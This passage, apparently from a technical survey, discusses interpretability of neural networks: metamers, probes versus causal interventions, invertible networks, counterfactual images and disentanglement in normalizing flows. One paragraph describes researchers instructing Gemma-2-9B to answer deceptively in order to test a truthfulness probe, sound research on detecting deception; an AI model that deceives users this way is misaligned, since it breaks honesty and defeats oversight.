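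For all ten standard vision networks, people recognized metamers from early layers but did little better than chance on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. Recognition declined in the same way for two networks that recognize spoken words and for vision networks trained without labels. Other networks usually couldn't recognize the late-layer metamers either, which suggests that each network ignores some differences because of its own peculiarities rather than because the task requires it.

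Training on adversarial examples made the metamers easier for people to recognize, though never as easy as natural images. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found that defences against small changes made networks less sensitive to changes that matter. They even altered images in ways that people judged to change the class but that provably left the networks' output unchanged. Despite the apparent conflict, a network could improve on the metamer test and get worse on Tramèr's, because the two studies searched for different things. Tramèr and colleagues looked for the smallest changes that would expose the fault, while Feather and colleagues started from noise and took whatever the search produced.

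The search method affects what metamers look like. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirmed that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognizable, but found that metamers made to satisfy several networks at once can look natural. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search. For the late layers of standard networks, it found images that other networks recognized far more often than the usual metamers, even though they were further from the original photograph. So recognizable pictures and apparent noise can both be equivalent to the same photograph at a given layer, and a few examples from one search method may misrepresent the whole set of equivalent images. An explicit inverse gives access to the whole set, although someone still has to choose which nuisance variables to try.

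A lossless hidden layer passes this test trivially, because only the original image exactly reproduces its code. Feather and colleagues similarly point out that a model that simply copies its input would pass, even though it couldn't recognize anything. For an i-RevNet, the test is informative only at the final projection.

### Readable variables that the answer does not depend on

Language models are not built to separate the information they use from the information they don't, so researchers have to test for the difference. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a probe for a property may succeed by detecting something correlated with it, as word frequency is with part of speech, and later layers may never use the property. The survey therefore does not count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.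 Two experiments from 2026 tested whether networks use the information they encode, in tasks simple enough for researchers to know which variables could matter.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a model has to know which of the brackets still open was opened last. Probes could also read the depth (the number of brackets currently open) from the hidden codes, as well as the distance between two brackets in the tree that describes the nesting.

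The researchers then removed the directions from which the probes read these variables. Removing the depth directions did not affect accuracy in the harder versions of the task, and removing a few distance directions barely affected it. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy substantially. Stopping the model's second layer from attending to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4 points.

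Depth and distance do play some part, however. The researchers also intervened on the vectors that an attention head compares to compute its attention weights, and found that the directions for depth and distance help determine those weights. The model can therefore do without these variables in one place while using them in another, so a claim that a network doesn't use a variable should specify where in the network it was removed. The models had only two layers with one attention head each, and Sharma and colleagues caution that tasks which combine several variables might show a weaker contrast.

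Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used arithmetic. Their transformers received a number N, a base B and a position D, and had to give the digit at that position when N is written in base B. The textbook formula is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B,$$

which means dividing N by B to the power D, rounding down, and taking the remainder after division by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 15.94, which rounds down to 15, and the remainder is also 15. Three models with ten layers each averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B that they had not seen.

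The models appeared to follow the formula. At the position of D in the prompt, linear probes recovered the power B^D with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient with an R² of 0.96. A linear function of N, B and D predicted the quotient with an R² of only 0.50, so the network had made the quotient easier for a linear probe to recover.

The researchers then tested which information at the position of D the model used for its answer. They ran the model on one prompt but replaced what the output positions read from the position of D with the corresponding information from a second prompt. A second prompt with a different N should have changed the answer if the output positions were reading the quotient, but it never did. A different B never changed the answer either. When only D differed, the model gave the second prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions were therefore reading D from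 this position and not the quotient, although the quotient was also available there.

A search for the connections that the models needed gave a similar result. The models still averaged 93.4% accuracy with about a fifth of the candidate connections, and N, B and D mostly reached the output separately. The output positions might compute the quotient after receiving the three numbers, so Darade and Thorat do not claim that the models never compute it.

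The probes had also recovered much of this information from the same networks before they were trained. The injectivity theorem for language models makes this less surprising, since N and B come before D in the prompt, so the code at D can identify all three numbers. The high R² shows that the quotient was also easy to extract, but not that the answer depended on it.

### Directions that identify the input and directions that affect the output

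In larger models, researchers rarely know the correct algorithm, but they can compare the directions a probe reads with the directions that affect the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model with 9 billion parameters. They instructed the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden code as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly small changes in them affected the model's choice between "True" and "False".

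Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. This is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the probe's top features had little apparent influence. Removing features that ranked highly in both changed the model's answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%.

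The contrast was smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%, when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The probe's other features therefore still had some influence. The result is better evidence that a probe is poor at identifying which features matter most than that it reads features with no effect.

Bell tested whether the directions that identify a prompt are also the ones that most affect a model's predictions. Using a set of texts, he calculated how small changes to a code in the middle of the network would affect the model's error in predicting the next token, and found the 128 directions with the largest effects. These directions accounted for about as much of the distance between prompts as would be expected of any 128 directions, which is roughly 18% in Mistral-7B, whose codes have 4,096 dimensions. So the differences that make a prompt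 recoverable were not concentrated in the directions that most affect predictions.

The same experiment shows how hard it is to say which directions a model uses. In Mistral-7B, removing the 128 most sensitive directions changed the predicted probabilities very little, by 0.06 nats on a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Keeping only those 128 ruined the predictions, changing them by 5 to 10 nats in Mistral-7B and two larger models. All seven models with over a billion parameters showed this pattern, and the older GPT-2 models showed the reverse.

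Part of the explanation is that removing 128 directions leaves 3,968 others. The set of sensitive directions was also unstable in the larger models, where Bell estimated it from only 200 texts. But the result is still a reason not to equate sensitivity to small changes with importance, because a small change along a direction can alter a prediction strongly even when the prediction still holds with that direction removed.

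Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to similar difficulties in neuroscience. Experimenters can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object. Interventions can mislead too. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches stops them from singing properly, while permanently destroying it causes only a passing deficit, apparently because the sudden silencing also disturbs other regions. In neural networks, later components can partly compensate when a researcher removes an attention head. Changing a variable gives much better evidence that the network uses it than a probe does, but the result reflects both the variable's normal role and the rest of the network's response to the change.

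### Whether explaining requires discarding

If a decision uses only a small part of the information a network keeps, perhaps an interpretable network should not keep the rest. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) includes this requirement, called information invariance, as one of four conditions in its definition of interpretability. A model should retain "only the input information that is sufficient for the task". A model that tells cats from dogs, for example, should drop the brightness of individual pixels.

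Their argument starts from the idea that a person understands a model only if the person can predict its outputs. Checking this for every possible input is hopeless. Even black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels come in 2¹⁰⁰ varieties, or about 10³⁰. The check becomes more manageable if a much smaller summary Z of the input X contains everything that matters for the output Y:

$$I(Y;X \mid Z) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad H(Z) \ll H(X).$$

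Under the first condition, someone who knows the summary Z learns nothing more about the output from the input. Under the second, Z carries far less information than the input. If both hold, the person only has to check how the output depends on Z. The hidden code of an invertible network meets the first condition but fails the second, because it carries exactly as much information as the input.

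This is a good argument against offering an entire lossless code as an explanation, but it is much less convincing against lossless networks. The two conditions apply to a summary, and not every hidden layer has to be that summary. In the fully invertible RevNet, the 1,000 logits satisfy both conditions. They determine the network's answer, so the rest of the code adds no information about it, and they are far smaller than the image. A person explaining the decision can leave out the nuisance variables even though the network still computes them. Barbiero and colleagues themselves allow for rewriting a model through a smaller summary when the original is too large to check.

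Feather and colleagues suggest that brains may work in a similar way. A system could represent which word someone spoke and who spoke it along separate directions, without discarding either. It could then recognize the word regardless of the speaker by reading only the direction for the word. On this view, recognition depends on separating the two variables and doesn't require losing information.

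A network can also keep information in the code but cancel its effect on the output. Suppose a change of background raises two hidden values by 5 each, and a class score adds the first and subtracts the second. The score doesn't change, though either value alone reveals the new background. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, looked for such effects by editing the backgrounds of photographs and found that separate groups of hidden units each retained a recognizable trace of the edit. Weakening the response of units that seemed to oppose the edit's effect on the output increased that effect on new images, as predicted. In one vision transformer, weakening a single set of 384 units increased the background's effect on one comparison between classes and reduced it on another.

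These results support the claim that a network can select information when it reads out its code, without earlier layers erasing anything. They do not show that networks usually do this by cancellation. The changes in the vision transformer were only 0.0001 or 0.0002 logits, and the background's contributions cancelled no more strongly than those of random changes to the code. In another network, the background's contributions reinforced each other.

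Cancellation would also complicate the explanation. In the example with two hidden values, the background does not affect the score. But if a researcher removes one of the values to test this, the background changes the score by 5, and the network appears to have been using the background all along.

An explanation can leave out information that the network keeps, but someone has to establish what is safe to leave out. In the fully invertible RevNet, the architecture determines this only for the final code, not for any earlier layer. The summary of that code is a list of class scores, which fully satisfies the condition of information invariance but is just the network's output. A person who asked why the network classified an image as a dog would learn only that "dog" had the highest score.

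## What running a network backwards can explain

With an invertible network, a researcher can turn the hidden code behind a decision back into a picture, which seems more informative than a list of class scores. But if the researcher leaves the code unchanged, the picture is just the original input, because

$$f^{-1}(f(x)) = x$$

for every input x and every setting of the weights. Whether a coupling block adds x₁² or 7x₁ to the second number, for example, its inverse turns the code of (3, 5) back into (3, 5). In exact arithmetic, a network with random weights returns a photograph as faithfully as a trained one does, so a perfect reconstruction is no evidence of what the network has learned. The i-RevNet recovered pure noise almost as accurately as photographs, although its training images contained nothing of the kind.

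### Inverting networks that lose information

Nobody can invert a conventional classifier exactly, but the errors in an approximate inversion can be informative. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, searched for images whose codes matched the code of a given photograph. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to reduce

$$\frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2} + \lambda R(x).$$

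Here Φ(x) is the code of the current image and Φ₀ is the code of the photograph. R(x) penalises images that look unnatural, mainly those with large differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

They applied the method to a close copy of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Reconstructions from the first few layers were almost identical to the original photograph, and those from later convolutional layers were increasingly fuzzy. The last layer holds only the 1,000 class scores, and reconstructing a photograph of a flamingo from it produced several flamingos or parts of flamingos, in different places and sizes. This suggests that the scores contain little information about where the bird was.

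Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, reached a different conclusion about nearly the same network. They trained a second network to predict each photograph from its code. Because training minimized the squared error, the best possible prediction is the average of all natural images with that code:

$$\hat f(\phi_0) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \phi = \phi_0].$$

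If a code fits a red car and a blue car equally well, the best prediction is a purple car. If the code doesn't specify the car's position, the prediction is a blur. Even from the class scores, Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered a photograph's colours and the rough positions of its objects, which the earlier method had lost. Most of this information was in the small scores of classes outside the top five. The earlier method matched the scores only approximately, which may be why it lost this information.

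A network trained on photographs can also guess details that the code does not contain. When Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted hand-designed features computed from greyscale images, the reconstructions had colours that were often correct for sky, sea, grass and trees, but sometimes wrong. To test whether AlexNet's class scores contained colour, they made green and blue versions of an image of a red apple and reconstructed each from its scores. The reconstructions followed the change, so the scores did contain the colour.

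The penalty R(x) also affects how the images look. When Mahendran and Vedaldi greatly reduced its weight, the average mismatch in the last layer fell from 8.5% to 5.3%, but the images barely resembled natural ones. In *Inverting Neural Networks* (2026), Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues used no such penalty. They started from random images and adjusted the pixels until a classifier gave a chosen digit a probability of at least 0.9. One of their classifiers, a version of the recent vision model DINOv3, recognized handwritten digits with 99.8% accuracy. The resulting images looked like random noise.

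As with metamers, the assumptions built into the search influence which of the many matching inputs it finds. An exact inverse needs no such assumptions, so if a researcher changes a code and decodes it, the picture depends only on the network and the change.

### Decoding a changed code

Jacobsen and colleagues tried this with the bijective i-RevNet. They took pairs of images, including faces, textures and ImageNet photographs, and moved in a straight line from one code to the other:

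$$\phi^t = t\,\Phi(x^0) + (1-t)\,\Phi(x^1), \qquad x^t = \Phi^{-1}(\phi^t).$$

Averaging the codes of two photographs and running the network backwards produced images in between the two, rather than the double exposure that averaging their pixels gives. These images were noisy, even when the originals differed only slightly, but most remained recognizable. Some changes, such as the rotation of an object in three dimensions, seemed to follow roughly straight lines in the code.

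The coupling block that adds x₁² shows why the intermediate images can look wrong. It turns the inputs (−3, 5) and (3, 5) into the codes (−3, 14) and (3, 14). The code halfway between them is (0, 14), which decodes to the input (0, 14). If every real input had 5 as its second number, as these two do, the decoded point would be unlike anything in the data. Bijectivity guarantees that every code decodes to some array of pixels, but the array may not look like a photograph, and training a network to classify does nothing to encourage realistic decodings.

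### Readable inversions without an exact inverse

Networks that are not invertible can produce clearer pictures than the i-RevNet did. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) compared two versions of ResNet-50, a conventional network, one trained in the usual way and the other on adversarial examples. At each step of adversarial training, an algorithm looks for the small change to an image that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns to classify the changed image correctly.

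The researchers adjusted a starting image to make its code, taken just before the class scores, match that of a target image. They added no penalty for unnatural pictures. With the standard network, the codes became nearly identical while the image still looked like the starting one. With the adversarially trained network, the image came to resemble the target, including when the search started from noise or the target belonged to a class absent from the training data. Images produced from codes between those of two pictures changed plausibly from one picture to the other.

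The two networks had the same architecture, so the difference came from training. A barely visible change to an image can probably change the standard network's code a lot, which lets the search match the target's code without making the image look like the target. Adversarial training stops many of these small changes from having such a large effect. When Engstrom and colleagues required the image to stay close to the starting image, they could still match the target's code in the standard network but not in the adversarially trained one.

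This weakens the link between losslessness and readable inversions. ResNet-50 has no exact inverse and its code is much smaller than the image, yet its inversions became recognizable once training changed what the code responds to. The i-RevNet has an exact inverse, but the images decoded from points between its codes were noisy. Engstrom and colleagues cite those images as evidence that the codes of invertible networks do not seem perceptually meaningful. That seems a little harsh, since Jacobsen and colleagues found most of the images recognizable, although an image can be recognizable without being a plausible picture.

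Adversarial training greatly reduces accuracy, from 76.1% to 57.9% on ImageNet. The evidence for readability consists largely of example pictures that the researchers judged themselves. Tramèr and colleagues also showed that adversarially trained networks can ignore changes that people consider important.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to differ for a network to give another answer. For a face that a network classifies as frowning, it might be the same face with a smile. An invertible classifier can produce one in three steps:

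1. Encode the image x as z = f(x).
2. Shift the code towards another class, giving z′ = z + αd, where d is a direction and α is the size of the shift.
3. Decode the result as x′ = f⁻¹(z′).

In the simplest case, the network has a single logit that is a linear function of the code, w·z + b. If d is the weight vector w, the shift changes the logit by exactly α‖w‖². For example, if w is (3, 4), ‖w‖² is 25, so an image with a logit of −10 reaches the decision boundary at zero when α is 0.4. A larger α moves it into the other class. Inverting the shifted code then shows what the change looks like, unless the inverse is unstable there.

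Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *ECINN*, used this procedure with generative classifiers, which model what the images of each class look like and choose the class that best fits the input. Each class has its own Gaussian in the code, centred on a mean μ. By the change-of-variables formula, the probability of an image under each class includes the same Jacobian factor, so the factor cancels when the classes are compared. If all classes are equally common,

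$$\log p(y \mid x) = -\tfrac12\,\|f(x)-\mu_y\|^2 + \text{constant},$$

and the class with the nearest mean wins.

Suppose cats have the mean (0, 0), dogs have the mean (4, 0), and a photograph has the code (1, 2). Its squared distance is 5 from the cat mean and 13 from the dog mean, so the network gives "cat" a probability of about 98%. To find the direction from one class to another, Hvilshøj and colleagues average the codes of all the training images that the network assigns to each class, then subtract the first class's average from the second's. They expect features unrelated to the class, such as the background, to cancel out in the averages. If the averages equal the two means, the direction from cat to dog is (4, 0).

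They then make two counterfactuals. The first lies exactly on the decision boundary, which in this example is at α = 0.25, with code (2, 2). The second lies well inside the other class. Its α is 0.8 plus half the first α, or 0.925, which gives the code (4.7, 2). The network classifies it as a dog with near certainty. The second coordinate stays at 2 throughout, so whatever it represents does not change.

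Hvilshøj and colleagues first tested the method on images in which the position of one white pixel determined the class and the handwritten digit beside it was irrelevant. The method moved the pixel and left the digit unchanged. On ordinary handwritten digits, it turned a narrow, tilted 1 into a narrow, tilted 0. On photographs of faces, it changed expressions while leaving hair and background much the same, but it had trouble opening and closing mouths, and some results looked unrealistic. Each counterfactual needs only one forward and one backward pass, whereas one competing method can evaluate the classifier up to a thousand times by default.

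For a network trained to detect lipstick, the counterfactuals changed the whole face, not just the lips, in almost the same way as for a network trained to detect heavy makeup. The researchers concluded that the lipstick network had learned to detect makeup in general, which they had not built into the data. This is plausible because the two labels nearly always go together. But the counterfactual changes the lips, eyes and cheeks at once, so it doesn't show that each of them affects the score. As with logit metamers, testing this would require changing each feature separately.

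The choice of direction can also add irrelevant changes. If dogs in the training set were more often photographed on grass, the difference between the average codes might be (4, 3), with the second coordinate representing grass. The counterfactual would then add grass, even though only the first coordinate affects the classifier's decision. Shifting the code along the classifier's weights avoids this problem, but a single direction in the code can still correspond to several visible changes.

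Generative classifiers gain these abilities but lose some accuracy. The networks in these experiments follow a 2020 design by Ardizzone and colleagues, with an adjustable weight in its training objective. According to Hvilshøj and colleagues, raising classification accuracy in this design lowers the quality of the generated images. Their invertible networks had error rates 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points higher than those of Inception-V3, a conventional network, for smiles, high cheekbones and heavy makeup, and 0.8 points lower for lipstick. However, Inception-V3 received higher-resolution images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of invertibility.

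Such a classifier also offers explanations without counterfactuals. For example, the distances between class means indicate which classes the network treats as similar. According to Hvilshøj and colleagues, Mackowiak and colleagues used class similarities, pictures of the decision space and heat maps to make these classifiers more trustworthy.

### Using a flow to explain another network

The classifier does not have to be invertible itself. In *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022) use a generative model to give images new coordinates, then change those coordinates step by step until the classifier confidently predicts the target class. A diffeomorphism is a smooth invertible map whose inverse is also smooth. A normalizing flow can provide an exact diffeomorphism, and Dombrowski and colleagues also propose an approximate version.

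Changing the coordinates makes a large difference to the result. Let g turn a code z into an image, let J be its Jacobian, and let ∇c be the direction in pixel space that raises the classifier's score fastest. A small step of size η changes the image by

$$\eta\,\nabla c \quad\text{in pixels}, \qquad\text{but by about}\quad \eta\,JJ^{\top}\nabla c \quad\text{in the flow's coordinates}.$$

Suppose real images vary a lot in the shape of the mouth and very little in a certain pattern of pixel noise, so that g scales the first direction by 10 and the second by 0.1. If the classifier is equally sensitive to both, a gradient step in pixel space changes both equally. A gradient step in the flow's coordinates changes the mouth by 100 units for every 0.01 units of noise. Using the flow's coordinates therefore amplifies changes that occur in real images and shrinks the barely visible ones that often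 fool classifiers.

This approach doesn't change the classifier's accuracy, but the explanation now depends on two models. A classifier might rely heavily on the noise pattern, and the counterfactual wouldn't show this because it would change the mouth instead.

Researchers have continued to develop such methods. *CeFlow* (2023) applies flows to tabular data and suggests that its results are faster and more stable probably because encoding and decoding are exact. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses a flow to find counterfactuals on which several models agree, with one setting that controls how much agreement is required. For images, *LeapFactual* (2025) and *CounterFlow* (2026) use flow matching, which trains a network to transform one distribution continuously into another.

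A more accurate generative model does not remove all the ambiguity. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) points out that models can produce the same distribution of images and still give qualitatively different counterfactuals. For example, suppose half the pictures in a collection show glasses (a = 1) and, independently, half show a hat (b = 1). One model uses the code (a, b) and another uses (a, a ⊕ b), where ⊕ is again XOR. Both codes are distributed like two fair coin flips, so both models fit the data perfectly.

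A picture with a hat and no glasses has the code (0, 1) in both models. Changing the first coordinate to add glasses gives (1, 1), which the first model decodes as glasses and a hat, and the second as glasses without a hat. A classifier that detects glasses would change its answer for both pictures, so both are valid counterfactuals, but the second wrongly suggests that hats matter to the classifier.

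### A test with people

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested whether counterfactuals from an invertible network help people find out what the network relies on. They compared the counterfactuals with a simple alternative, a grid of example images sorted by the network's scores.

The researchers generated pictures of two imaginary eight-block animals, Peeky and Stretchy, so that they could control what distinguished them. Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards and Stretchy has the same pair moved outwards, but in a narrow middle range the position of the legs doesn't show which animal it is. In that range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so a network could gain accuracy by using colour. Outside that range, Stretchies tended to have rounder blocks, which added no information beyond the position of the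 legs. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the animal.

The network was a flow with a linear classifier on its code, and it classified 96.7% of test images correctly. The researchers changed one attribute at a time to see which ones the network used. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of its decisions, changing the colour 7.1%, and changing the block shape 3.9%. Changing the background reversed 2.6%, but not in a consistent direction, so the researchers counted the background as irrelevant.

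These measurements also show how a lossless code can keep a feature that hardly affects the decision. Changing the background moved the code further on average than changing the animal's colour (60 against 54), but in a direction almost perpendicular to the classifier's weights.

In a first study with 43 valid participants, only 49% of those who saw the sorted examples recognized that colour mattered, which left room for improvement. The main study had 240 participants, recruited through an online platform, with 80 assigned to each of three kinds of explanation. After watching tutorial videos and passing comprehension tests, they saw 50 images and judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. They earned a £0.40 bonus for each correct answer.

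One group saw the sorted examples. Another saw counterfactuals, with each row showing one animal changing as its code moved along the classifier's weights. The third saw "concepts", which are images with highlighted regions that correspond to patterns in the network's activations. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task or copied their answers, the researchers analysed 192 responses. The table shows the share of correct answers:

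| Attribute | Relevant? | Sorted examples | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of legs | yes | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour of animal | yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape of blocks | yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background colour | no | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | no | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Before collecting the data, Sixt and colleagues predicted that counterfactuals would beat the examples. The overall difference of 3.7 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). Concepts did much worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

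Although the totals were similar, counterfactuals helped people notice the legs and the colour but made them worse at judging the background. All three differences were statistically significant, but the researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance. Counterfactuals probably helped with the legs and the colour because each row showed the same animal with these features changing. With the sorted examples, people had to notice a tendency across many different animals. Many expected every image to fit a rule, and most of those who reasoned this way missed the colour bias.

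The participants' written answers explain their errors about the background. The background changed slightly along the rows, by about 0.045 on a scale where the legs changed by 0.66. Of the 21 people who mentioned this change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. They were partly right, because changing only the background typically moved the network's logit by 0.52, almost as much as the 0.58 for block shape. Their answer counted as wrong because the background had no consistent effect in either direction.

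The result weakens the case for building an invertible network mainly to explain its decisions. Sorted examples need only a network's outputs, so they work for any classifier, and people who saw them did about as well overall as people who saw counterfactuals. The two groups had only 62 and 71 valid participants, so counterfactuals could still have a modest advantage. The participants were also not specialists, and they had to identify relevant features in artificial images, not explain individual decisions. Counterfactuals may be more useful when a feature has a weak but consistent effect, as colour did here, and when people can check separately whether the other visible changes matter.

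## Whether the coordinates of a normalizing flow have meaning

The counterfactuals of Peeky and Stretchy moved a code along a direction that could involve many coordinates. A flow would be easier to explain if each coordinate had its own meaning, so that one set the position of the legs and another set the colour. Researchers call a code disentangled if each coordinate corresponds to one such factor. Training doesn't ensure this, even though it pushes a flow towards independent Gaussian coordinates and factors such as pose and lighting often vary independently too. A dataset has many possible codes with independent Gaussian coordinates, and most of them mix the factors together.

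### Rotating a Gaussian code

Suppose a flow has found the two factors that distinguish a set of portraits. The first coordinate is how broadly the person smiles and the second is how bright the lighting is. A portrait with the code (1, 0) has the log density

$$-\log(2\pi) - \tfrac12(1^2 + 0^2) = -2.338.$$

Rotating every code by 45 degrees turns (1, 0) into (0.707, 0.707). Its log density is still −2.338, because the density depends only on the distance from the centre. Rotation also preserves volume, so the Jacobian factor in the change-of-variables formula stays the same. Every portrait therefore has the same likelihood under both encodings, and both have an exact inverse. But in the rotated encoding, raising the first coordinate alone broadens the smile and darkens the lighting.

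The training objective does not favour either of these codes. The architecture might favour one, but not necessarily the one a person would choose.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, describe this as an old problem in statistics. A model is identifiable if the data and the training objective determine its code uniquely, up to trivial changes such as reordering the coordinates. Linear models with Gaussian factors are often not identifiable, because a rotation of the factors fits equally well. Non-Gaussian factors solve the problem in the linear case. For example, if two factors are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, their codes fill a square. A 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond, in which the first coordinate can reach 1.41 only when the second is 0. The rotated coordinates depend on each other,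 so independent component analysis, which looks for independent coordinates, can reject them.

### Nonlinear maps that preserve independence

Because flows can compute nonlinear functions, the ambiguity returns even for non-Gaussian factors. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the function that turns factors into data is unrestricted.

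Children's ages and heights are closely related, but a child's height percentile among children of the same age is independent of age. Age and this percentile together determine height, so they form a lossless code with independent coordinates. Height and the child's age percentile among children of the same height form another. Independence gives no reason to prefer one pair over the other. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd consequence that any observed variable could count as one of the independent components, even the brightness of a single pixel in a photograph.

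Rotation can mix even two independent factors that are uniform between 0 and 1, if each is first converted to the standard Gaussian value with the same percentile. This conversion takes the point (0.841, 0.5) to (1, 0). Rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.707, 0.707), and converting back to percentiles gives (0.760, 0.760). Applied to every point, this procedure mixes the two factors, yet the results are again independent and uniform.

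Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for any probability density with two or more independent coordinates, infinitely many invertible maps leave the distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. So if one model's code matches the true factors, another model generates the same distribution of images from a code in which each coordinate mixes all the factors. A method that uses only the images can't determine which model has the matching code.

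The theorem covers arbitrary models and data, so it doesn't show that any particular flow will mix its factors. Real images may have structure that a suitable architecture can use to separate them. To test how much this helps, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders (VAEs), which encode each image as a probability distribution over codes and learn to rebuild the image from a random sample. They used six training methods designed for disentanglement on seven datasets with known factors.

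The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. The researchers found no reliable way to recognize a good model without labels. Settings that did best on one dataset and measure matched or beat randomly chosen settings on a different dataset and measure in only 54.9% of trials, which is close to chance. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a model can count as disentangled on one measure but not on another. None of these models was a flow, but the theorem applies to flows as well.

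### How labels can fix the axes

Labels can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the coordinates for smile and lighting both have a variance of 1 in studio portraits, but variances of 4 and 0.25 in holiday portraits. Rotating the code by 45 degrees leaves the studio distribution unchanged, but gives the two coordinates a correlation of 0.88 in the holiday portraits. A model that has to keep its coordinates independent within each label therefore can't use the rotated code. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* proves that extra information, such as a label or a time, identifies the components if it affects their distributions strongly enough and in diverse enough ways.

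Sorrenson, Rother and Köthe (2020), in *Disentanglement by Nonlinear ICA with General Incompressible-flow Networks (GIN)*, developed such a result for invertible networks. Their theorem assumes that, within each label, the true factors are independent Gaussians, and that any other variation is noise unrelated to the label. For n factors, it requires at least 2n + 1 labels, whose means and variances must differ in sufficiently varied ways. It also assumes unlimited data and a flow that exactly fits the distribution for every label. Each true factor then equals one coordinate of the flow, apart from a shift and a change of scale, and the remaining coordinates contain only noise.

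The proof compares the log density of an image under two labels. The Jacobian term is the same for both, so it cancels, which leaves quadratic functions of the true factors z and the flow's coordinates w. With enough labels, one can solve for each factor:

$$z_i = \sum_j \left(a_{ij}\,w_j + b_{ij}\,w_j^2\right) + c_i.$$

The same argument gives a formula of this form for z_i². But squaring the right-hand side produces fourth powers unless every b is zero, and products such as w₁w₂ unless only one a is nonzero. That formula can contain neither, so each factor must be a linear function of a single coordinate.

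GIN, the network in the paper's title, uses affine coupling blocks but makes the entries of s add up to zero, so each block preserves volume. Sorrenson and colleagues expected this to make a coordinate's standard deviation a good measure of its importance, as in principal component analysis.

The first test of GIN used artificial data with two factors, eight noise variables and five labels, the minimum the theorem allows. The network correctly gave importance to two coordinates if the groups of points with different labels overlapped enough. When they didn't, it tended to split one factor into several. Three labels worked about as well as five, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but apparently not necessary.

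They then trained GIN on 240,000 handwritten digits from the EMNIST collection, using the digit as the label. They identified 22 coordinates with a broadly interpretable effect. Eight changed properties of the whole digit, such as its slant, height and line thickness. The other 14 affected particular strokes, and one changed only the lower right stroke of a 2.

This is probably the best example of a flow with readable coordinates, but it goes beyond what the theorem guarantees. With ten labels, the theorem covers at most four factors, and Sorrenson and colleagues acknowledge that handwriting almost certainly has more. Nobody knows the true factors of handwriting, so they judged the coordinates by looking at how the digits changed as they varied each coordinate. Some coordinates still mixed factors, such as width and slant.

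### Identifying factors without labels

Two results from 2026 show that flows can recover factors without labels if one makes other assumptions.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) restricts the map from codes to data by defining factors as variables that change the data in perpendicular directions. Suppose raising the smile coordinate by 1 moves the image 10 units in one direction, while raising the lighting coordinate by 1 moves it 1 unit in a perpendicular direction. After a 45-degree rotation of the code, the two new coordinates move the image in directions only about 11 degrees apart, so the requirement rules out this rotation. If both factors moved the image equally far, the rotated directions would still be perpendicular, and the requirement would allow the rotation.

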